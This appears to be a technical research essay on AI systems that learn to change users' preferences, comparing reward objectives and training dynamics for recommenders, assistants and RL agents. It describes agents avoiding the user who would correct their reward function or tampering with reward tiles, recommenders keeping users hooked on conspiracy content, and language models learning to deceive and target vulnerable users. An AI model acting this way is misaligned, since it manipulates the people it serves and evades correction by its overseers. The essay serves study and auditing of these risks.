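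For Bob, both added scores come from his natural self, since he stays natural under inaction. Leaving him alone earns 30 per step, and continued exposure earns 100 − 200 = −100. Smaller weights would also work. Natural Bob scores each exposure 110 points lower than being left alone, so a combined weight of about 0.82 on his scores gives the required penalty of 90.

The same weights fail for the person whose two selves would both rather be left alone. The original self prefers inaction by only 5 points, while continued influence raises the momentary score from 5 to 20. With equal weights, leaving the person alone earns 5 + 10 = 15 per step and influence earns 20. Removing the incentive would require a combined weight of at least 3 on the original self. No fixed weight removes it for everyone, because the weight needed depends on how the selves' scales compare.

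### Scoring by the starting preferences

A more thorough remedy takes the later selves out of the calculation. The system maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

so the preferences Bob starts with score every step. If he starts out natural, showing him conspiracy content costs 110 points each time and never pays off, whatever the horizon.

If Bob starts out influenced, the same objective favours showing him the content at every step. This counts as influence because he would return to his natural state if the system did nothing. Even if he recovered by chance, the system would influence him again over his objections, because it would still use his starting preferences to score exposure at 100. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since influenced Bob would ask for more of the content.

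Lock-in can also affect someone whose starting preferences are harmless. In *Overcooked*, a player who cares only about plates might wander to the far side of the kitchen and carry an onion back, because it is on the way and helps the score. That one onion would move θ from 0 to 0.5, and the player would then spend more time on onions and deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves the starting preferences therefore has a reason to stop the player from using the onion.

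This objective can even push people away from their starting preferences, as the example of the would-be poet shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, he then scores each step of that life at −10. Suppose that his ambitious self would score the same steps at 10, and that both selves score the initial push and his ordinary life at 0.

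Over ten steps, pushing Derek into poetry scores 90 by his starting preferences, and leaving him alone scores 0. An assistant rewarded by his starting preferences should therefore push him, even though this replaces the ambition it was serving with an aversion. By his preferences at each moment, pushing him scores −90, so an assistant given the momentary-preference reward would leave him alone. The first assistant would push him even if, as a poet, he scored each step at −1,000, because its total leaves out the scores he gives as a poet.

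Charlie is a similar case. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so his assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to want three. The result scores 0, the best possible, under his original preferences and −5 under his new, anxious ones.

### Using the inaction baseline

To avoid lock-in, a designer can score each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the AI had done nothing. Or the designer can keep rewarding the AI by the person's current preferences, but allow only policies under which those preferences change exactly as they would if the AI did nothing. The table compares these two objectives with the others, including ParetoUD, which allows only policies that every one of the person's selves finds at least as good as inaction.

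| Objective | Bob, starting natural | Bob, starting influenced | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentary-preference reward | Shows him the content if H is at least 3 | Keeps showing it | Leaves him alone |
| Starting preferences | Leaves him alone | Keeps showing it | Pushes him into poetry |
| Preferences under inaction | Leaves him alone | Shows it once, then stops | Pushes him into poetry |
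| Momentary-preference reward, influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Stops at once | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Stops at once | Leaves him alone |

Scoring by the preferences a person would have if the system did nothing removes the incentive to keep Bob influenced, because he would have recovered after one step without the system. It doesn't help Derek, who would keep his ambition if nobody pushed him. His ambitious self therefore scores every step, and the assistant still pushes him. It doesn't stop clickbait either, since a reader who never saw any would still be trusting and would score it above news. This objective also doesn't reward helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone.

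The baseline doesn't have to be a good policy. For the robot at the concert, Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a default of asking every guest for ID, which would be a nuisance. They reward the robot for serving guests who would have had a wristband under that default. The robot can't change who those guests are, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands. It also doesn't have to ask every guest for ID.

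Forbidding influence removes the incentive by definition, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Under this rule, Diana's trainer may not nudge her, and a tutor is in violation if pupils come to enjoy mathematics. The rule also makes no exception for small effects, and almost anything a feed shows will change someone's preferences a little.

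Kanwal and Tran propose a softer rule, which limits how far a system may depart from a baseline at each step and in total. This budget limits the harm but leaves the incentive in place. If the budget allowed Bob to spend up to *m* steps influenced, the system could save those steps for the end of the episode and gain 90*m* − 110 points, so it would benefit from using the whole budget whenever *m* is at least 2.

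### A veto for every self

ParetoUD protects natural Bob at any horizon. Each exposure lowers the total reward by 110 under his reward function, so any policy with even a small chance of showing him the content scores below inaction and fails the ParetoUD test.

The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could encourage either. Taylor rates staying undecided as the worst outcome now, and would still do so as a cook or as a teacher, so the rule permits both kinds of encouragement.

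ParetoUD's weakness is that it lets every reachable self veto an action, including selves that only manipulation could produce. Suppose the system could show Bob articles that debunk conspiracy theories. Natural Bob scores them at 20, which is better than being left alone, but influenced Bob scores them at −150, which is worse than his −100 for inaction. ParetoUD therefore rejects the articles because influenced Bob would object, even though he doesn't exist and never would under this policy. To ignore him, someone would have to decide that his preferences are illegitimate, and the rule's appeal is that nobody has to decide that. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is too cautious for many settings. They suggest that if it permits no useful action, that may be a reason to question whether to build the system.

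### Optimising the current reward function

The remaining remedy changes how the system plans. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can alter the reward function they run on. Under "current-reward-function optimisation", an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at step *k* uses the function it has at that step to judge the whole future:

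$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $\Theta_k$ is the reward function at step *k*, and *m* is the last step. If the function later changes, the agent adopts the new one and plans again. It may therefore undo its earlier work, and its designer has to decide whether the agent should take this into account when it plans.

The test case is a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and 1.

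A standard agent adds up the reward that its current reward function gives at each step, just as the momentary-preference reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that time. Its best policy is to set the rewards for diamonds and rocks both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would earn 3 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone under the correct function.

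An agent that optimises its current function and anticipates later changes expects that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. It leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks. If an agent ignores later changes, it plans as if it will always collect rocks, so the possibility of correction doesn't affect its plan. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it.

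Everitt and colleagues derive both results from causal diagrams. They assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world and not future reward functions. Under these two assumptions, the agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence it. For the agent that anticipates changes, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. The only incentive that agent can then have regarding its reward function is to preserve it.

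Whether an agent ignores or anticipates changes may depend on the training method. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available actions will follow it, may naturally ignore changes. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally anticipate them.

Now let Bob's preferences be the reward function. Both kinds of system leave natural Bob alone and keep showing conspiracy content to influenced Bob. They differ when his preferences are about to change. Suppose influenced Bob is about to recover for good, and the system could prevent it. A system that anticipates changes predicts that it will stop showing him the content once he recovers. Influenced Bob scores each step with the content at 100 and each step without it at −100, so the system would give up as much as 200 points per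 remaining step to prevent his recovery. A system that ignores changes would give up nothing to prevent it, and if Bob recovered, it would leave him alone from then on. This makes it safer than a system that serves his starting preferences forever.

The AI can still change people as a side effect. It would push Derek into poetry because he currently wants that, and stop once he hated it. If his ambition then returned, the AI would start pushing him again. Everitt and colleagues rule out an incentive to alter the reward function, but not side effects like this one.

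The privacy assumption is also far less plausible for a person than for a program, because people act on what they want. A player who loves plates but comes to like onions will deliver fewer plates, whatever the robot does next. So even a robot that ignores later changes in its own objective would have a reason to keep the player away from the onions.

People may not be state-based either, since natural Bob may object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as to seeing the content. In that case, the failed assumption would help him, because a system serving his current preferences would have a reason to protect them. But if influenced Bob objected to losing his new beliefs, the system would have a reason to protect those too.

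## Whether a trained system would find the optimal policy

Whether a designer needs any of these remedies depends partly on whether training would produce a policy that influences people. The calculations so far assume that all rewards and transitions are known. Training lacks this information and adjusts the system gradually, using only the rewards that followed the actions the system took.

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims about incentives that people often conflate. An incentive is "present" if a behaviour would increase the reward. It is "revealed" if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is "hidden". It is "pursued" if the trained system behaves that way. The break-even formulas give the conditions under which an incentive is present, but they don't show whether it would be revealed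 or pursued.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* assumes that the algorithm responds optimally to its users, because modern systems interact with people frequently and learn from abundant data. This assumption seems reasonable for predicting the next click, but it is less convincing for slow changes in people. De Pasquale and colleagues report that sparse data and delayed feedback make long-term outcomes such as satisfaction and retention hard to optimise.

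### What training needs

A system can't learn what conspiracy content does to Bob unless someone sees the content during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the general point with a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A trait that correlates with reward becomes more common even though the reward function doesn't include it. But if no available action displays the trait, training can't change how common it is.

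Occasional exposure may still not be enough. Suppose a system can't tell which state Bob is in, and shows him the content with probability *x* at every step. Bob's state depends only on the previous action, so he is influenced with probability *x*. The expected reward per step is

$$10(1-x)^2-200x(1-x)+100x^2=10-220x+310x^2$$

which is lowest at *x* = 0.355. Many training methods make small changes in whichever direction raises the reward. Such a method pushes *x* down to 0 from any starting point below 0.355 and up to 1 from any starting point above it. A system that starts by acting at random (*x* = 0.5) ends up showing Bob the content all the time and earns 100 per step. A system that starts at *x* = 0.1 ends up leaving him alone and earns 10, although the optimal policy is the same for both.

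The optimal policy is easier to find if the system can tell Bob's two states apart. As long as Bob is sometimes influenced, showing him more of the content while he is in that state always raises the long-run average. Once the system shows influenced Bob the content more than about 71% of the time, showing it to natural Bob raises the average too. The system can learn the first step from people who already believed in conspiracies when they joined. This is one reason Carroll and colleagues find it more plausible that training covers the relevant preference states when the data come from many people.

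The training signal also has to cover the break-even horizon. If changing Bob takes five steps and the system is trained only on the reward from the next five steps, that reward includes the loss from changing him but none of the later gain.

Even with a long enough signal, training has to credit the later reward to the action that caused it, and everything that happens in between adds noise. Separating two policies' average totals by two standard errors takes about 8σ²/*d*² trials of each, where *d* is the difference between the averages and σ is the standard deviation from trial to trial. In the 15-dish *Overcooked* game where blocking the plates loses one dish, blocking earns 392 points instead of 390. If totals have a standard deviation of 20, the robot needs about 800 games of each policy to detect the difference. Over ten steps with Bob, the difference is 700 points, so a single trial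 of each policy is enough even with a standard deviation of 200.

### Greedy recommenders that retrain on their own data

Many recommenders predict a score for each item and show the one that scores highest. They can be less short-sighted than they look, depending on what the score measures. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by their predicted effect on session watch time. That time depends on the current video and on everything the recommender shows afterwards, so predicting it partly means predicting the recommender's own later behaviour.

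Suppose the company repeatedly deploys the recommender, records how long sessions last and retrains the predictor on the new data. Carroll and colleagues argue that this cycle is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. Retraining estimates the long-term value of each action under the current policy, and choosing the highest-scoring item then improves on that policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, the cycle converges to the policy that maximises the long-term metric. The researchers had heard from practitioners who knew this, but they knew of no published version of the argument.

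Let *x* be the combined state of the world and the person, and let $Q_h^{\pi}(x,a)$ be the expected reward over the last *h* steps of a session if the system takes action *a* now and follows policy π afterwards. With one step left, this is the immediate reward, so choosing the action with the highest value is optimal after one retraining. The data for the second retraining come from a policy that already acts optimally on the last step, so the predictions for two steps left are also correct. After *n* retrainings with accurate estimates, the recommender acts optimally whenever *n* or fewer steps remain. A session of *H* steps therefore needs at most *H* retrainings, and often far fewer.

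For Bob, two are enough. Suppose the first recommender always does nothing. With ten steps left, accurate predictions would be:

| Policy that produced the data | Natural Bob, show content | Natural Bob, do nothing | Influenced Bob, show content | Influenced Bob, do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always does nothing | −120 | 100 | 80 | −10 |
| Policy after the first retraining | 800 | 100 | 1,000 | −10 |

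In the first row, showing conspiracy content to natural Bob has a very low predicted score, because the old policy would stop straight afterwards and influenced Bob hates that. The same predictions favour continued exposure if he is already influenced, so the first retrained recommender shows the content only to influenced Bob. Under that policy, a first exposure leads to nine steps at 100. The second retrained recommender therefore shows conspiracy content to natural Bob whenever at least three steps remain, which is the optimal policy. At every stage, the recommender only picks the item with the highest predicted score.

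The argument is weakest in its assumption that the predictions are accurate. A recommender that always does nothing produces no data about exposure, so the numbers in the first row would have to come from random trials, other users or lucky extrapolation. The predictor also needs enough information to tell the two Bobs apart. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of long-term value are hard to obtain, that users and content keep changing between rounds, and that real recommenders often filter and reorder items to add variety. The argument gives good reason to expect retraining to push a system towards the long-horizon optimum, but little indication of how far a real system would get.

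Retraining can't give a system a longer horizon than that of the metric it optimises. If the score is the probability of the next click, each round of retraining produces another policy that maximises that probability. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is best thought of as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises. A recommender that ranks items by predicted session watch time has a horizon of one session, and one that ranks them by predicted 30-day retention has a horizon of 30 days, although both choose one item at a time.

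### When an outer loop reveals the incentive

The way developers select among systems can also give those systems a longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 by adding an outer training loop to short-sighted learners. They mostly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%.

In the main test, a learner either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so constant cooperation gives a reward of 0 per step and constant defection gives −0.5. Like changing Bob, cooperating lowers the reward now but leads to a state with higher reward. Cooperation is optimal at any discount factor above 0.5, but the learners used a discount factor of 0, under which defection is optimal.

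These learners almost never settled on cooperation on their own, but they often did with the outer loop, especially when the population was large (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and selection was frequent. A second test gave similar results. In that test, a learner predicted two random numbers and could make one easier to predict at the next step by getting the other wrong.

Surprisingly, population-based training had this effect even when it compared learners on a single step. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 at each later step, while the cooperators earn 0. Selection may copy the defector after its first step but soon works against it, because its earlier defection lowers its later rewards. When population-based training was replaced with an outer loop that maximised total reward, cooperation appeared only if the total covered more than one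 step.

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop, cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. So a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. The learner's estimates mixed rewards from periods when it mostly cooperated, and cooperation earned 0, with rewards from periods when it mostly defected, and defection earned −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was for the current step. The setup was rather contrived, because each run began in a hard-coded state with an artificial memory of a bad experience with defection. Without these, the learner always defected.

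These tests contain no people whose preferences could change, but the same paper also includes a news simulation in which users' preferences do change. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender learns only to predict which article the current user will click. Showing users a topic makes them more interested in it, and users who like what they see visit more often. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, selecting for accuracy every ten steps in some runs and not in others.

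Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users shifted faster as well, and after a few hundred steps a single type typically made up nearly all the visits. Greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the drift, because among equally accurate recommenders, selection was associated with more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The simulated preferences did change, but the researchers emphasise that they built this response into the model. Their results are evidence that an outer loop can amplify such changes. The pattern depended on the starting mix of users being roughly even and on that mix shifting faster than individual interests.

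Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, another got the benefit. In Bob's case, one system would receive the −100, and another would replace it before he started giving scores of 100. Rotation brought cooperation close to its original level in the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in the worst case. Rotation failed in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and came to need different recommendations.

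A company that tries two versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with better retention is running a similar but much weaker outer loop. To find a system's real horizon, an auditor therefore has to check the period each training label covers, the discount factor, the episode length, and the period over which the company compares versions.

The auditor could also adapt the cooperation test to measure the horizon experimentally. The auditor could set up an action that reduces reward by 0.5 now and adds 1 after *d* steps, then increase *d* until training no longer produces the action. The auditor would need to run the whole process, including retraining and selection, because testing the inner learner alone could miss the longer horizon. A negative result would be ambiguous because either a short horizon or too little training could cause it.

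### Language models trained on feedback

Language models can learn to exploit feedback over a single reply. Carroll and colleagues point to sycophancy, where a model infers something about the user's state of mind and tailors its answer to win approval. The model doesn't have to change the user's preferences to do this, because it can agree with the views the user already has. If the approval comes from paid annotators who read other people's conversations, the direct incentive is to influence the annotators.

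Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on approval from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

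At least in simulation, training therefore taught the system which actions earned high reward and which users to use them on. Ordinary checks could miss this, since a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable users.

The experiment establishes a change in feedback. A deceived user has new beliefs, and so a new preference state under the broad definition of θ, but a thumbs-up doesn't show that the user now wants different things. The vulnerable users were also already vulnerable, so the models could gain by finding them, without having to make anyone vulnerable. The study is therefore good evidence that training can find manipulative strategies, but weaker evidence that it can find a long change that requires giving up reward, like the five-step version of Bob's.

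A model that reasons explicitly about what will earn reward might work out that influencing the person's preferences would do so, without having to find this by trial and error. *Physics of RL*, a more recent paper on which strategies training favours in general, uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes such reward-seeking reasoning more likely to emerge. In the toy model, enough diversity lets this reasoning dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

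The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. During a training course, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result. Both experiments measure the model's own leanings, not changes in a user's preferences or feedback.

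Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups and models. An auditor could use it to track any observable sign of influence, such as talking users out of an earlier request. An increase from one stage of training to the next would show, well before the behaviour dominates, that training favours it. The auditor would still need to measure users' preferences separately.

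### What an auditor would need to measure

The horizon is probably the easiest quantity to establish, because most of the relevant information is in the company's code and records. Some of it is public, including YouTube's use of session watch time in 2016 and Pinterest's choice to plan only to the end of a session.

An auditor also needs to know how often the system takes actions that might influence people, and with whom. Logs can provide this information, but averages are not enough if the system treats 2% of its users differently. Williams and Carroll could check for this because they had created the users and knew which ones were vulnerable. On a real platform, someone would first have to work out who is vulnerable.

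Estimating the rewards $r_0$, *c* and $r_1$ requires data on the same people before, during and after a change. The Google ad experiments come close, though they measured clicks rather than what people wanted. Engagement is still the right measure for predicting how a system that maximises engagement will behave. But to find out whether people's preferences changed, the auditor needs evidence from outside the reward, such as repeated surveys.

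Those surveys would have to separate real change from the kind of noise that Keswani and colleagues found in answers to repeated questions. Krueger and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and colleagues that gives some evidence of how quickly beliefs respond to content. In that work, a single exposure to a news story made people more likely to believe it, and repeated exposure increased the effect, except for extremely implausible claims. Researchers would have to follow people for much longer to estimate *k* and the relapse rate δ.

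Finally, the auditor needs a comparison group to show how preferences would have changed otherwise. A platform could randomly assign some users to a simpler recommender for several months and survey both groups. To test the retraining argument, it could also keep an old version running and check whether each new version moves people further from the comparison group. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. They added that nobody had studied how much noisy estimates, changing conditions and added variety limit the influence of deployed systems.
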